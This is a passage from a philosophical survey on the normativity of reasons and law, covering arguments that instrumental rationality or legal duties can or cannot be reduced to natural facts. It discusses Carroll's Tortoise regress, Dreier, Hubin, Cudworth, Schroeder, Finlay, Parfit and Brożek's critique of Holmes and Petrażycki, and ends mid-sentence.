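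A Humean might point to motivation. Hubin (1999), in *What's special about humeanism*, argued that Humean theories connect reasons with motivation in a way that other theories don't. The smoker who wants to stop already has a desire that could move him, but he may have none that would move him to protect his daughter. The two friends' remarks do differ in this way, but the difference answers Hampton only if a reason's authority consists in its connection with motivation, and that needs arguing for.

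Another reply is that the instrumental norm is no stranger than the rules of deductive logic, which naturalists use. That may reassure someone who worries about instrumental rationality, but it doesn't help a naturalist who objects to objective authority in general, because Hampton can raise the same question about logic. She also argued that people rely on objective authority when they adopt the scientific view of the world. Presumably they think others ought to accept it because the evidence supports it.

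Hampton's choice between accepting both norms and accepting neither, however, leaves out the reductionist. He keeps the instrumental norm, but says that for the smoker to have a reason not to buy cigarettes is just for not buying them to serve what the smoker wants. He then denies that the second friend's remark has the kind of authority Hampton described, and may look for a similar account of the first friend's remark. To refute him, she would have to show that the instrumental norm really has this authority, not just that we talk as though it did. Hampton might have said more about this had she lived. A review of the book, also called *The authority of reason*, reports that she was making significant revisions and had reached only the third of nine chapters.

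### What the Tortoise said to Achilles

Dreier's argument rests on a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in *Mind* in 1895. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that it received no response in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had replied at once to an earlier puzzle of his. The dialogue is now a classic of the philosophy of logic.

In Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise asks him to write down part of a proof from Euclid:

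- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then mentions two kinds of reader who needn't yet accept Z. The first agrees that Z is true if A and B are, but doubts A or B. The second accepts A and B, but doesn't agree that Z is true if they are. Achilles thinks both had better give up Euclid for football. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second kind of reader and to force him by logic to accept Z.

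Achilles asks him to grant the link, and he does, once Achilles has written it down as a further premise:

C: (A ∧ B) → Z

Achilles supposes that the Tortoise must now accept Z. But the Tortoise points out that someone might accept A, B and C without seeing that Z is true if all three are. So Achilles adds that as well, and after it another:

D: (A ∧ B ∧ C) → Z

E: (A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D) → Z

The Tortoise accepts each premise as soon as Achilles writes it in the notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

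Achilles needed modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", but he mistakenly wrote it down as one more thing to believe. *Constructivism and particularism* points out that seeing that this rule is valid is a different mental operation from reasoning with it. A schoolboy might recite the rule for carrying tens but never apply it. Teaching him a second rule, that he should apply the first, won't help if he only learns to recite that too.

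### Dreier and the person who won't take the means

Dreier applied this to a rule he called M/E, for means and ends. Under M/E, if you desire something and believe that a certain action will bring it about, you ought to perform that action. Dreier argued that a desire to follow M/E can't be what makes it binding, though Humeans who think that every norm depends on a desire might say it is.

Suppose the woman wants to stay dry and believes that taking the umbrella will keep her dry, but she isn't at all moved to take it, because she doesn't follow M/E. If we gave her a desire to follow M/E, she would believe that taking the umbrella would satisfy that desire too. But to act on this belief, she would have to take the means to something she desires, and she doesn't do that.

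| Stage | The Tortoise accepts | The woman desires |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A and B | To stay dry |
| First addition | C | To follow M/E |
| Second addition | D | To do what would satisfy her desire to follow M/E |
| Result at every stage | He doesn't infer Z | She doesn't take the umbrella |

Other norms, such as etiquette, do depend on a desire. A man who cares nothing for etiquette may start to write thank-you letters once he realises that his hosts will otherwise stop inviting him. His desire for invitations gives him a reason to follow the rules of etiquette, but only because he already follows M/E, and so takes the means to what he wants. According to the encyclopedia, Dreier concluded that nobody can be given reasons at all unless she accepts instrumental rationality, and that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". So he defended something close to the Humean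 position, but conceded that M/E doesn't depend on a desire in the way other norms do.

Peter Railton used the regress in 1997 to answer a sceptic who asks why he should be practically rational. Railton thought anyone who asks this wants to know whether being rational would advance his ends, and so already relies on instrumental rationality. If the sceptic replies that instrumental rationality is only one of his ends, which he could drop, the regress shows that it can't be. But the sceptic can agree with this. He may think of instrumental rationality as a capacity he has and still ask why he should exercise it.

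### From a rule to a norm

Carroll's dialogue gives us good grounds to think that a rule of inference is not a further premise, and Dreier's version gives us good grounds to think that the means–end rule is not a further desire. To refute the reductionist, someone would have to show instead that the means–end rule is an objective norm. The fact that the rule isn't one of the woman's desires does not seem enough to show that it binds her independently of them.

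But the woman may instead lack a disposition to do what she thinks will get her what she wants. Most people have this disposition. It is a psychological fact about them, and it is what descriptive instrumental rationality attributes to them. Similarly, the schoolboy needs practice in carrying tens, and after enough practice he simply carries them. Neither case requires a norm to explain why one person acts and another doesn't.

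An objective norm wouldn't help Achilles either. In 2009, Korsgaard used the same regress against philosophers who believe in irreducible normative facts. Suppose it is a fact that the woman ought to take the means to her ends. She can accept this and ask why she should apply it to the umbrella. If we tell her that she also ought to apply it, she can ask about that too. The encyclopedia suggests replying that calling a fact normative already means that it requires something of her, so if she asks why she should act on it, she hasn't understood what it is. This seems fair, but the reductionist gave much the same reply when the woman asked why her dislike of getting wet should matter. A critic who accepts the reply from a believer in normative facts needs a further reason to reject it from the reductionist.

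Even if we need a disposition in order to respond to reasons, it also doesn't follow that the disposition has authority over us. People couldn't follow advice without a memory, but nobody infers that memory is a norm. The encyclopedia's objection to Dreier is that, even if only someone disposed to take means to her ends can have practical reasons, this doesn't settle what those reasons are. The Tortoise may have a reason to believe Z because the evidence supports it, even though he won't draw the inference. Likewise, the woman may have a reason to keep a promise that serves none of her ends. So the regress supports neither the critic nor Dreier's restriction to instrumental reasons.

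The claim that the Tortoise is doing something wrong is normative, but we assume it when we read Carroll's dialogue, and the regress doesn't prove it. Without that assumption, we can still say that Z is true if A and B are, which is a fact of logic. Even if logic does require something of the Tortoise, he might comply by giving up A instead of accepting Z. Broome held that logic can require us to believe what follows from our other beliefs without giving us a reason to believe it.

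Brunero (2005) also rejected the conclusions that Railton and Dreier drew from Carroll's regress. He thought it shows only that instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. If he is right, the commitment isn't a further end, but we can still ask whether it consists in facts about a person's psychology. Dreier's argument does refute Humeans who think the means–end rule binds people because they want to follow it. But a Humean can say what reasons consist in without claiming this.

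### Hubin's reply that nothing grounds the norm

Hubin defends the latter kind of Humean. He begins with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw that was off. Quinn couldn't see how this disposition gave him even a weak reason to turn on radios. Hubin agrees, but says that valuing something is more than being disposed to do it. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings without valuing it. He suspects that Quinn would still have objected if the example had included pleasure when radios were on and regret when they were off. Quinn would have asked what makes any of these states a source of reasons, as Korsgaard did.

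Hubin sets out the difficulty as three claims:

1. Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
2. Ends can't pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
3. Reason can't evaluate ends in themselves.

Together they imply that practical reason endorses nothing. Hubin gives up the second claim, whereas critics expect the Humean to give up the third and admit a norm about ends. He appeals to Hart's rule of recognition, which settles whether other rules are valid but is itself neither valid nor invalid. Similarly, Amelia's ultimate ends are neither advisable nor inadvisable in themselves. They are facts about her, and for an action to be rationally advisable "just is" for it to be suitably related to these facts. Hubin thinks that those who demand a reason for the ends repeat Kelsen's mistake of supposing that the basic norm must be valid too.

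This is a constitutive explanation, because it specifies what having a reason consists in without citing a further norm. If it is true, it stops the regress. But Hubin admits that the comparison with law is imperfect, since we ordinarily use "valid" only within a system of rules, whereas we talk about reasons in many ways. He claims only that we sometimes talk about reasons to evaluate actions from the standpoint of the agent's own values, and that the Humean theory explains this use.

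Hubin acknowledges that when he calls an action rationally advisable for someone, he isn't recommending it. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. He therefore has two answers to whether people ought to take effective means to their ends. In the sense of "ought" that his theory explains, they trivially ought to. But if "ought" expresses the speaker's acceptance of norms that recommend the action, he sees no reason to think that they ought to.

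The triviality here is different from that of the king's commands. Hubin's Humean can still tell Amelia something she doesn't know and may not want to hear. Only the general claim that she ought to serve her ends is trivial, because it follows from what "ought" means in this use. But the woman with the umbrella may have been asking about the other use. She can accept that carrying the umbrella is advisable from the standpoint of her own values and still want to know what to do. Hubin says that the theory doesn't answer this question, and that anyone is free to find the questions it does answer uninteresting. A reductionist who wants to explain all normative language must also explain her question. Hubin's remark about accepting norms suggests that he could treat the other "ought" as expressing an attitude. That would avoid an objective norm, but it wouldn't reduce that "ought" to facts about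 her ends.

### One exception or an open door

If we set Hubin's reply aside and grant that the instrumental norm is objective, how much a Humean must concede depends on which argument persuaded him. Dreier's argument would commit him to a single exception and explain it. Desires can give people reasons to follow the rules of etiquette or morality, but they can't give people the means–end rule, because desires provide those reasons only if that rule is already in place. A Humean who leaves the rule unreduced for this reason isn't being arbitrary, and he needn't accept any moral norm that holds regardless of desires.

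Hampton's argument also matters for morality, because if science leaves room for one norm with objective authority, a naturalist can't reject moral norms merely because they are supposed to have such authority. But this doesn't establish any moral norms. The naturalist may still doubt that we could know what they require, or ask why people disagree about them more than about taking the means to one's ends.

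Korsgaard's conclusion is the strongest, because she thought that the instrumental norm can't exist unless there are also norms about which ends to adopt. A Humean who accepted her argument would have to give up his theory altogether. She would still have to show that the required ends are moral ones, since a norm telling each person to look after her own future would also require some ends. (Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, doubts that there is an instrumental norm to begin the argument from.)

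The Humean may have to allow more than one exception. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* reports that most philosophers now see no special problem about instrumental rationality, because the doubts about it turned out to be cases of a broader doubt about whether we ought to be coherent. It also seems incoherent to intend two things that one believes can't both be done, or to refuse to intend what one believes one ought to do. If the woman ought to take the means to her ends because she would otherwise be incoherent, she presumably ought to avoid these faults too. The Humean would then have several norms to account for, but not yet a moral one. Kant compared a doctor who wants to cure his patient with a poisoner who wants to kill his victim, and both can be coherent.

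## From 2005 to 2011: can reasons be reduced without a prior norm?

Korsgaard, Hampton and Dreier argued about one norm, that of taking the means to one's ends. Their arguments resemble an older and more general one by Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century Cambridge philosopher, against people who trace all obligation to commands. The treatise containing it was published posthumously in 1731. If Cudworth's argument is sound and applies as widely as it seems to, reasons cannot be reduced to facts of any kind.

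### Cudworth's argument

Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, reconstructs Cudworth's objection to the view that whenever we ought to do something, this is because God has commanded it. If a neighbour orders you to bring him his slippers, you don't acquire a duty to bring them. God's commands must therefore have something that the neighbour's lack, which Cudworth called authority. A natural account of this authority is that we ought to do what God commands. But the view must explain this obligation too, and the only explanation it allows is that God commanded us to obey him. That command wouldn't bind people unless they were already bound to obey God, in which case it would add nothing. Cudworth concluded that the obligation to obey is "older than all laws".

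The argument depends on the word "because". Someone who held only that our duties and God's commands always coincide could consistently add that God has commanded us to obey him. The difficulty arises for someone who says that the commands explain the duties.

A critic can make the same argument about facts other than commands. Suppose a Humean says that whenever the woman ought to do something, it is because doing it would serve her desires. Most facts about a person and an action create no duty, such as, in one of Schroeder's examples, the fact that someone is exactly thirty miles south of a piece of paper on which the action is written in Sanskrit. So the critic asks what is special about serving a desire. If the Humean answers that people ought to do what serves their desires, he has to explain that "ought" too, and as Dreier showed, a further desire can't explain it.

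Holmes faces the same question about predictions. He holds that a merchant has a legal duty when she can expect a court to make her pay, but not when she can expect a storm to ruin her barley. The critic will say that the difference must lie in a duty to heed the courts, and that no prediction explains this duty. Kelsen's principle that an "ought" can come only from another "ought" would lead to the same conclusion.

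Schroeder is suspicious of the argument because it would rule out any single explanation of everything we ought to do. It would refute, for example, the theory that we ought to do whatever brings about the most good, and the theory that we ought to follow rules nobody could reasonably reject.

### Prior norms and constitutive explanations

Schroeder's diagnosis begins with an ambiguity in "we ought to do what God commands". Let G(x, a) mean that God has commanded x to do a, and O(x, a) that x ought to do a. The sentence could mean either of these:

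For all x and a: G(x, a) → O(x, a)

For all x: O(x, obeying God)

The upper formula could be true even if nobody had any duties, because God might never have commanded anything, whereas the lower one implies that everybody already has a duty. The upper formula is enough to distinguish God from the neighbour with the slippers, but Cudworth's argument requires the lower one, which doesn't follow from the upper one.

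Pointing this out rarely changes the minds of philosophers who find the argument persuasive, and Schroeder thinks he knows why. The upper formula seems to need something to make it true, and in familiar cases a more general duty makes it true. For example, a poetry teacher tells his student Rachel to write each morning about whatever she is thinking about. On Thursday she is thinking about Phil's smile, so she ought to write about it. This is a prior-norm explanation because it cites a more general duty (to write about what she is thinking about) and a fact that makes that duty apply to the case. Schroeder calls this kind of explanation the Standard Model and suspects that many philosophers assume every explanation of a duty must follow it.

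Cudworth and his follower Richard Price thought that a man who promises to meet Sally for lunch at a diner already has a duty to keep his promises. On their view, his promise makes going to the diner a way of fulfilling that duty, rather than turning an indifferent act into a duty.

If every explanation of a duty depended on a prior duty, Cudworth would be right, but it would also follow that there is something everyone ought to do. Suppose John ought to ski because he likes skiing, and Jim ought to help his sister study for her law school admission test. On this view, explaining why their duties differ would require a duty that they share. Many people who doubt that morality is objective easily see why John should ski but struggle to see how anything could bind everyone regardless of what they are like. They may be mistaken, but it would be surprising if their position were incoherent.

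Outside ethics, explanations seldom work like this. A figure is a triangle because it has three straight sides, and we don't need an earlier triangle to explain that. In Schroeder's example, Marcus is north of Chicago because he is in Milwaukee. To be north of Chicago just is to be in a place north of Chicago, and Milwaukee is such a place, so we don't have to find some other place that Marcus was already north of.

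The reductionist's reply about the woman with the umbrella was a constitutive explanation of the same kind. If for her to have a reason to carry it just is for it to spare her something she dislikes, he doesn't need a prior duty to avoid what one dislikes, just as the geometer doesn't need a prior triangle. The believer in divine commands can likewise say that for someone to have a duty just is for God to have commanded the act.

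Cudworth and Price foresaw this reply and had a separate argument against it. Price pointed out that if "right" meant "commanded", then "obeying a command is right" would mean only that obeying a command is obeying a command. G. E. Moore later made a similar argument famous. But both arguments work only against claims about what words mean. Water is H2O, even though the claim is not trivial and a person who understands both terms can still wonder whether it is true. A reductionist can likewise claim to have discovered what reasons are, not what the word "reason" means.

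Schroeder concludes that Cudworth's argument can't by itself refute reductions. It succeeds only if the reductionist's constitutive explanation fails, and a critic needs independent grounds for thinking it fails. Schroeder believes that Korsgaard, and Hampton on one reading, overlooked this when they used arguments of this form against reductions in general.

His diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't support any particular reduction. A follower of Holmes can now say that for the merchant to have a legal duty just is for a court to be likely to make her pay. Cudworth's argument doesn't refute this claim, but Hart's example of the man who bribed the court still counts against it.

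### Ronnie, Bradley and the party

In *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder (2007) defended his own constitutive account, which he called Hypotheticalism. In his main example, Ronnie and Bradley are invited to the same party. Ronnie likes to dance, and Bradley can't stand it. The prospect of dancing seems to give Ronnie, but not Bradley, a reason to go, and something in their psychologies seems to explain the difference.

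On Schroeder's account, for a fact R to be a reason for a person X to do an action A is for X to have a desire for some p such that the truth of R is part of what explains why X's doing A promotes p. Doing A promotes p if it makes p more likely than it would be if X did nothing:

Pr(p if X does A) > Pr(p if X does nothing)

Let R be the fact that there will be dancing at the party, A going to the party, and p Ronnie's dancing tonight. Suppose the chance that he dances is 0.9 if he goes and 0.05 if he does nothing. Going then promotes p, and R helps to explain why, because his chance would stay low if there were no dancing at the party. So R is a reason for Ronnie to go. Unlike Ronnie, Bradley has no desire to dance, so R isn't a reason of this kind for him. If he wants to see an old friend who will be there, his reason to go is that the friend will be there.

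According to Schroeder's *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, the dancing is also a reason for Bradley to stay away. The definition implies this only if staying away makes him more likely to avoid the dancing than doing nothing would. That holds if his friends will collect him at eight unless he tells them not to, but not if doing nothing means spending the evening at home. A Humean could instead compare staying away with going to the party, which would change the account of promotion but keep the idea that reasons depend on desires.

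If someone asks Ronnie why he should go, he can answer that there will be dancing. His liking for dancing is a background condition that makes this fact count in favour of going, not part of his reason. Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, also rejects the idea that Ronnie has a more basic reason to do what he desires, because no desire could explain that reason without incoherence. On this account, having a reason just consists in having the relevant kind of psychology. The account therefore doesn't use the norm that the critic asks for to explain why Ronnie's desire matters.

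The usual objections are that a theory like this gives people both too few reasons and too many. Katie's need for help seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, but not everyone has an obvious desire that helping her would serve. Schroeder answers that people with quite different desires may all have some desire that helping her would promote. According to McPherson, in *Hypotheticalism*, this answer requires an "extremely relaxed" notion of promotion. Schroeder allows, for instance, that someone who wants to get home on time has a reason to do anything that has some chance of getting her there. This makes it easier to believe that everyone has a reason to help Katie, but it also gives Ronnie a reason to climb into a stranger's van because it might be going to the party.

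Schroeder replies that such reasons exist but weigh very little. He also denies that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it, so a person with only a faint desire connected with Katie could still have a weighty reason to help her. Something else must then make some reasons weightier than others. Schroeder, who holds that all other normative properties can be explained in terms of reasons, gives a separate account of weight. If that account relied on an unexplained standard of what deserves weight, a critic would have found an unreduced norm, though not the instrumental one.

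### Finlay's case against the instrumental norm

Schroeder's account does not start from the instrumental norm, but Finlay goes further and denies that there is such a norm. In *Against All Reason?* (2009), he sets two conditions for a norm of reason. People must be able to violate it, as Korsgaard also thought. It must also be reasonable to expect people to follow it, so that anyone who uses her reason can recognise the demand as legitimate.

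He starts from the simple rule that if you desire something, you ought to do what is a means to it, and revises the rule wherever it demands too much. It can't require superhuman feats or means you don't know about. If a man can give his wife a sapphire ring only by stealing one, the rule must allow him to give up the plan. It also can't apply to everything people desire. Someone may value world peace but believe that only slaughtering half the world's population could achieve it. They needn't pursue peace that way, and it would be unreasonable to demand that they stop valuing it.

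So Finlay replaces desire with intention. Let I(y) mean that a person intends an end y, B(z) that she believes z is a necessary means to it that she can take, and O(...) that something ought to be the case. His final version is:

(I(y) ∧ B(z)) → O(I(z) or not I(y))

That is, she ought either to intend the means or to stop intending the end. Finlay agrees that this is reasonable but objects that nobody can fail to do it. Intending an end means intending to act to bring it about, so anyone who intends an end already intends to do whatever is necessary.

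It doesn't follow immediately that she intends the particular means she has identified, since people don't intend everything they knowingly do. In Finlay's example, a man turns on the light to see the kitten and avoid stepping on it. He knows that this will startle the fish, but he doesn't intend to startle them. Finlay answers that turning on the light is part of the man's plan for finding the kitten, and startling the fish is not. As long as the man believes he has to turn on the light, he will direct his efforts at doing so, and Finlay thinks that intending to turn it on consists of nothing more.

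Finlay argues that a smoker who lights another cigarette after resolving to quit isn't a counterexample, because he can still quit later, so refusing this cigarette isn't a necessary means. Suppose instead that the man resolves never to smoke after midnight and then lights up at one o'clock. Finlay can't imagine him doing this while still intending not to smoke after midnight. Either he has given up the intention, or he has told himself that it isn't yet midnight on the Pacific coast. He may still wish he didn't smoke, but that isn't the same as intending not to. Finlay would presumably say the same about Broome's man on the windowsill, who sings until the flames reach him.

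This is hard to test, because whenever someone fails to take the means, Finlay can say that the person has dropped the end. But we usually have other evidence of people's intentions, such as what they say and what they have planned for tomorrow, and it may suggest that the smoker never changed his mind. Finlay admits that people have intentions they aren't thinking about and may act against them. He suggests that in such cases the person's memory has failed, or the person doesn't really intend the end at that moment. That may be true in some cases, but not obviously in all.

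Finlay's opponents have two other replies. If Hubin was right about Milgram's volunteers, a norm can guide people who are unable to violate it, and Finlay's first condition is too strict. Finlay's argument also covers only necessary means. The professor who paid the dean for a contract she could have kept for nothing reached her end, but by inferior means. Finlay acknowledges in a note that critics could try to base an instrumental norm on the choice of inferior means, though he thinks he could extend his argument to cover it.

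Finlay doesn't conclude that we should stop telling people what they ought to do. In his view, "ought" is always relative to an end. A viewer of a crime documentary might say, "The murderer should have used a gun." She isn't endorsing murder or reporting a command of reason. She means that a gun would have served the murderer's purpose. Writing Oy(z) for "z ought to be done, relative to the end y", we can state a general principle:

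If x desires y and z is the means to y, then Oy(z).

Finlay accepts something like this principle but says it has no authority over anyone. A particular "ought" has authority for a person only to the extent that she cares about the end in question. When the brother says his sister ought to carry an umbrella, he tells her how to stay dry, and nobody needs to add that she ought to take the means to staying dry.

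A rationalist will ask why it matters whether the woman stays dry, if no norm makes it matter. Finlay answers that failing to satisfy a desire always matters "to that desire itself". This can only be a figure of speech, because nothing can matter to a desire. The literal claim must be that the woman wants to stay dry and won't if she leaves the umbrella behind. That gives her a motive. But if she asks, with no end in mind, what she ought to do, Finlay has to say that her question is incomplete, though some philosophers think it is the most important question she could ask.

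### Parfit's objection

In *Normativity*, Parfit set out to clarify rather than defend the view that there are truths about reasons that nobody can explain in non-normative terms. His examples were the badness of suffering and the reason that someone in a burning building has to jump. He thought that naturalists, who identify such truths with natural facts, were right that the truths exist but mistook them for the natural facts that have normative importance. It is a natural fact that jumping will save the person's life. Parfit thought it was a different kind of fact that this counts in favour of jumping, and that no fact about her desires or about what jumping would cause could be the same fact. He argued for the view in *On What Matters* (2011).

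Parfit explained the view partly by analogy. Suppose an empiricist said that 5 + 3 = 8 is true because people who add 3 to 5 nearly always get 8. We would answer that he had misunderstood arithmetic, even if he was right about what people do. Parfit thought that normative concepts, like those of logic and time, form a basic category that we can't explain in other terms. Thomas Nagel reacted similarly to reductions of value. In a passage that Schroeder quotes, he insisted that objective values must be "objective values, not objective anything else".

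The charge of confusing two facts doesn't apply to Schroeder as it stands. He distinguishes the dancing from the fact that the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, and he identifies the second with a more complicated fact about the dancing, Ronnie's desire and what going to the party would make likely. Parfit would reply that this complicated fact is also a natural one. But the claim that no natural fact could be normative needs an argument, and the impression that the two are very different isn't enough. Heat doesn't seem much like the motion of molecules either. Parfit could answer that the ordinary idea of heat leaves open what heat is, for science to discover, whereas the idea of a reason leaves nothing similar open. This would be a real difference if he could establish it. A reductionist will say that competent speakers can fail to know what reasons consist in, as they once did with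 heat.

A reductionist must still avoid using the word "reason" for something else. In a separate paper from his article on Cudworth, Schroeder (2005) discusses a religious tract that argues for God's existence from the fact that atoms hold together. Physicists explain this by the strong nuclear force, so if we needed God to explain it, God would have to be the strong nuclear force. That is a puzzling claim, and surely not what believers have in mind. An account of reasons would be just as disappointing if the things it called reasons did nothing we expect reasons to do. Schroeder's account does well with Ronnie, since the dancing can motivate him and is what a friend would mention in advising him to go. It does less well with Katie, whose need is meant to be a reason even for people who don't care about her.

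Parfit's own view also leaves something unexplained, since he said that we soon reach normative truths with no further explanation, such as that suffering is bad. Väyrynen, in *A Wrong Turn to Reasons?*, argues that even obvious and necessary truths may have explanations, and that we can reasonably ask what makes a fact a reason. He wants a constitutive answer, one that says what being a reason consists in, just as his being older than his sister consists in their ages and the order between them. Philosophers who take reasons to be the most basic normative facts can't answer by citing values or duties, because they explain those by reasons. Väyrynen notes that a reduction would meet the demand, and that reducing reasons needn't eliminate them or make them less real, though he doesn't claim that any reduction is true. So both sides stop explaining somewhere, Parfit at the truth that certain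 facts are reasons and the reductionist at a claim about what it is for a fact to be one.

### A recent naturalistic account

More recent naturalists have drawn on the sciences. In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2024) uses game theory, cognitive science and evolutionary theory to defend the view that reasons depend on the practical natures of rational individuals and their interactions. He argues that since reasons are meant to affect real people with limited abilities, we should expect an account of reasons to fit what scientists have learned about such people. Parfit could reply that beliefs about reasons, rather than reasons themselves, affect people. Engineers likewise act on their beliefs about numbers, but we don't expect biology to explain what a number is.

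Jurjako accepts much of his opponents' framework. He begins from Parfit's distinction between theories that base reasons on the objects of our desires and theories that base them on facts about the person. He also sets out to explain how categorical reasons could emerge, whereas some Humeans deny that there are any. But he gives up the idea that reasons are independent of the natures of all agents, which for Parfit is most of what needs explaining. Even a complete evolutionary history of why people treat others' needs as reasons would describe only what moves them and what they believe. The naturalist still has to claim that normative reasons consist in facts of this kind, which the history doesn't establish.

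One chapter of the book deals with a problem that any such claim may face. Some naturalists compare reasons to colours. Perhaps a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light, and similarly a fact is a reason for someone if it would move her when she was calm and well informed. The philosopher David Enoch asked why these conditions should be the ones that count. If the naturalist answers that calm and well-informed people are better at recognising reasons, he has assumed that the reasons already existed. If he answers that people ought to defer to their calmer selves, he has brought in a norm. He could say instead that most people care about being calm and informed when they choose. That is a fact about them, but it gives him no grounds for applying these conditions to someone who doesn't care.

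### Why this reduction and not another?

A constitutive explanation does stop the regress of norms. If reasons consist in what Schroeder says they consist in, there is no further norm that makes Ronnie's desire matter, and the critic can't produce one by asking "why?" again. But we can stop the regress equally well by identifying duties with God's commands, with what brings about the most good, or with what courts are likely to do. So stopping the regress is no evidence that an account is correct. The reductionist still has to say why we should accept this reduction rather than one of those.

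Schroeder argues for starting with desires. To find out what makes a shape an ellipse, he says, we should compare ellipses with egg shapes, which resemble them but aren't ellipses. Eve would be a bad example for understanding what it is to be someone's ancestor, because everyone descends from her and we would have nobody to compare with her descendants. Katie's need is a bad example too, because it is a reason for everyone. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie but not for Bradley, so we can look for the difference between them.

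But promises also give reasons to some people and not to others. The woman who promised to keep a child dry has a reason to carry an umbrella. Her brother lacks that reason, and her promise seems to explain the difference. Generalising from her case might lead us to a different reduction, or to a prior norm about keeping promises. Schroeder has further arguments for preferring cases like Ronnie's, but he describes his overall argument as highly defeasible.

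Having to choose between reductions doesn't seem to renew the regress, or at least seems to be no special problem for the reductionist. A critic might say that the regress has only moved, since we now need a norm for deciding which reduction to accept. But to ask which reduction is correct is to ask what reasons are, not what anyone should do about them. Chemists also had to decide which theory of water to accept, and that doesn't mean water consists partly of a norm.

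Chemists, however, could begin with samples that everyone agreed were water. Reductionists and their critics agree that Ronnie has a reason to go to the party, but they disagree about whether Katie's need is a reason for someone to help her even if they have no desire that helping would serve. A Humean can keep his account simple by denying that it is, but Parfit would say that the account then leaves out a real case of a reason.

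## Brożek from 2010 to 2017: the charge that reduction defeats itself

Brożek argues that every reduction of duties leaves some norm unreduced. He developed this argument in a short essay of 2010, a Polish book of 2012, a reply to a reviewer in 2013 and an English article of 2017. The essay criticised one man's reduction, and the article extended the criticism to everyone who tries to reduce all norms to facts.

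In the essay, Brożek asked two questions of any scientific theory of law: what law is, and how legal norms become reasons for action. He thought that Petrażycki had answered only the first and could no longer avoid the second once he began to advise legislators. In Petrażycki's theory, ordinary people act on their emotions, but the legislator uses knowledge of human motivation to reach a goal. Brożek called this legislator a "super-human". He asked why the rules of instrumental rationality bind the legislator, and why they are so unlike legal and moral rules. Petrażycki explained neither, so Brożek concluded that the reduction was "only partial" and suffered from a kind of "schizophrenia".

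Brożek thought better science would not have helped. The same essay discusses Wojciech Załuski, who used evolutionary psychology to explain why people obey authority and have a sense of justice. Załuski also argued that John Rawls's political theory fits what biologists have learned about human nature and that libertarianism doesn't. Brożek replied, "So what?" Even if Rawls's principles fit the biology, that isn't what gives them authority over anyone.

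The essay doesn't mention Holmes, who enters the argument in the book *Normatywność prawa* (The Normativity of Law), which Brożek (2013) summarised for his reviewer in *O Normatywności prawa*. There he held that Petrażycki, when discussing legal policy, and Holmes, when discussing judges, each admit at least one normative rule. In 2017 Brożek concluded generally that in any such reduction an irreducible norm "must appear". Two examples can't establish this, so the conclusion depends on a dilemma he puts to anyone who tries to avoid it.

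### Two translations of one norm

Brożek's test case is the norm "Do not harm others". A follower of Holmes turns it into the prediction that if x harms y, the court will order x to redress the damage. A follower of Petrażycki turns it into the claim that if x imagines harming y, x will have a legal emotion that moves him not to do it.

Brożek calls this kind of view radical naturalisation. The relation he has in mind is material equivalence, which holds between two statements when both are true or both are false. A command is neither, so let D be the statement that x has a duty not to harm y, and H the conditional about the court:

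D ↔ H

In elementary logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose x never whistles. Then it is true, in this sense, that if x whistles the court will make him pay, and the same translation gives him a duty not to whistle. So Holmes needs a conditional about what the court would do if x harmed y. The double arrow also leaves open which side explains the other. Someone who believes in objective norms could accept the formula for a country with perfect courts, and add that the courts act as they do because people have these duties. A reductionist must also claim that the duty consists in what the court would do.

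In *Law in mind*, Próchnicki (2019) thinks Petrażycki's version amounts to "strong reductionism, or even eliminativism". He objects that people who talk about a contract usually mean what the parties have to do, not what anyone feels. Brożek argues instead that even if the translations succeed, each theorist still relies on a norm he hasn't translated.

| | Holmes | Petrażycki |
|---|---|---|
| What duties reduce to | What courts will do | Emotions about imagined acts |
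| Who escapes the reduction | The judge | The legislator |
| Norm left over, according to Brożek | Maximise social utility | Take effective means to one's goals |

### The bad man and the judge

In the 2017 article, Brożek first applies the charge to Holmes's bad man. Predictions of what courts will do are useful to the bad man because he always chooses what benefits him most. If Holmes meant that the bad man ought to choose this way, he reduced legal duties to facts only to help people fulfil another duty, a prudential one. Brożek calls this "methodological schizophrenia" and says that Holmes would have to explain why prudential duties are genuine when legal duties are only facts.

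But Brożek concedes that Holmes can avoid the charge. Perhaps the bad man does maximise his utility, and Holmes was only describing him. Then the bad man's prudence is one more fact, and Holmes hasn't relied on any norm.

Brożek thinks this defence fails for the judge. As Haack pointed out, a judge deciding a case isn't predicting her own decision, and Holmes himself said that judges have a duty to weigh social advantage. Brożek has "no doubt" that this duty can't be reduced to a prediction.

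Holmes's complaint about the judges supports Brożek here. Holmes invented the bad man, so he could describe him as he liked, but the judges were real. If they were neglecting their duty, that duty can't consist in what they actually do.

Even so, Holmes needn't accept an irreducible norm, because the judge's duty might consist in facts about other people, such as that lawyers and citizens criticise judges who neglect social advantage. Holmes would then need one reduction for the merchant and another for the judge, which would be untidy, but both would reduce duties to facts.

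Brożek also makes the duty more demanding than Holmes did, turning Holmes's weighing of "considerations of social advantage" into a norm to maximise social utility. Suppose a judge thinks carefully about what a ruling against the brewer would do to trade, then follows an old precedent because merchants have relied on it. She has weighed social advantage, whether or not she has maximised it. A duty to weigh looks more like a professional standard than a duty to maximise does, and it is easier to believe that a profession's standards consist in facts about its members.

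### Advice for legislators

Brożek allows that the bad man's prudence may be a mere fact about him, but he never considers the same defence for Petrażycki's legislator. It seems to be available. Let L be a law that allows bailiffs to seize a tenant's furniture after two months without rent, and let E be a fall in the number of tenants who owe rent. An expert in legal policy might report:

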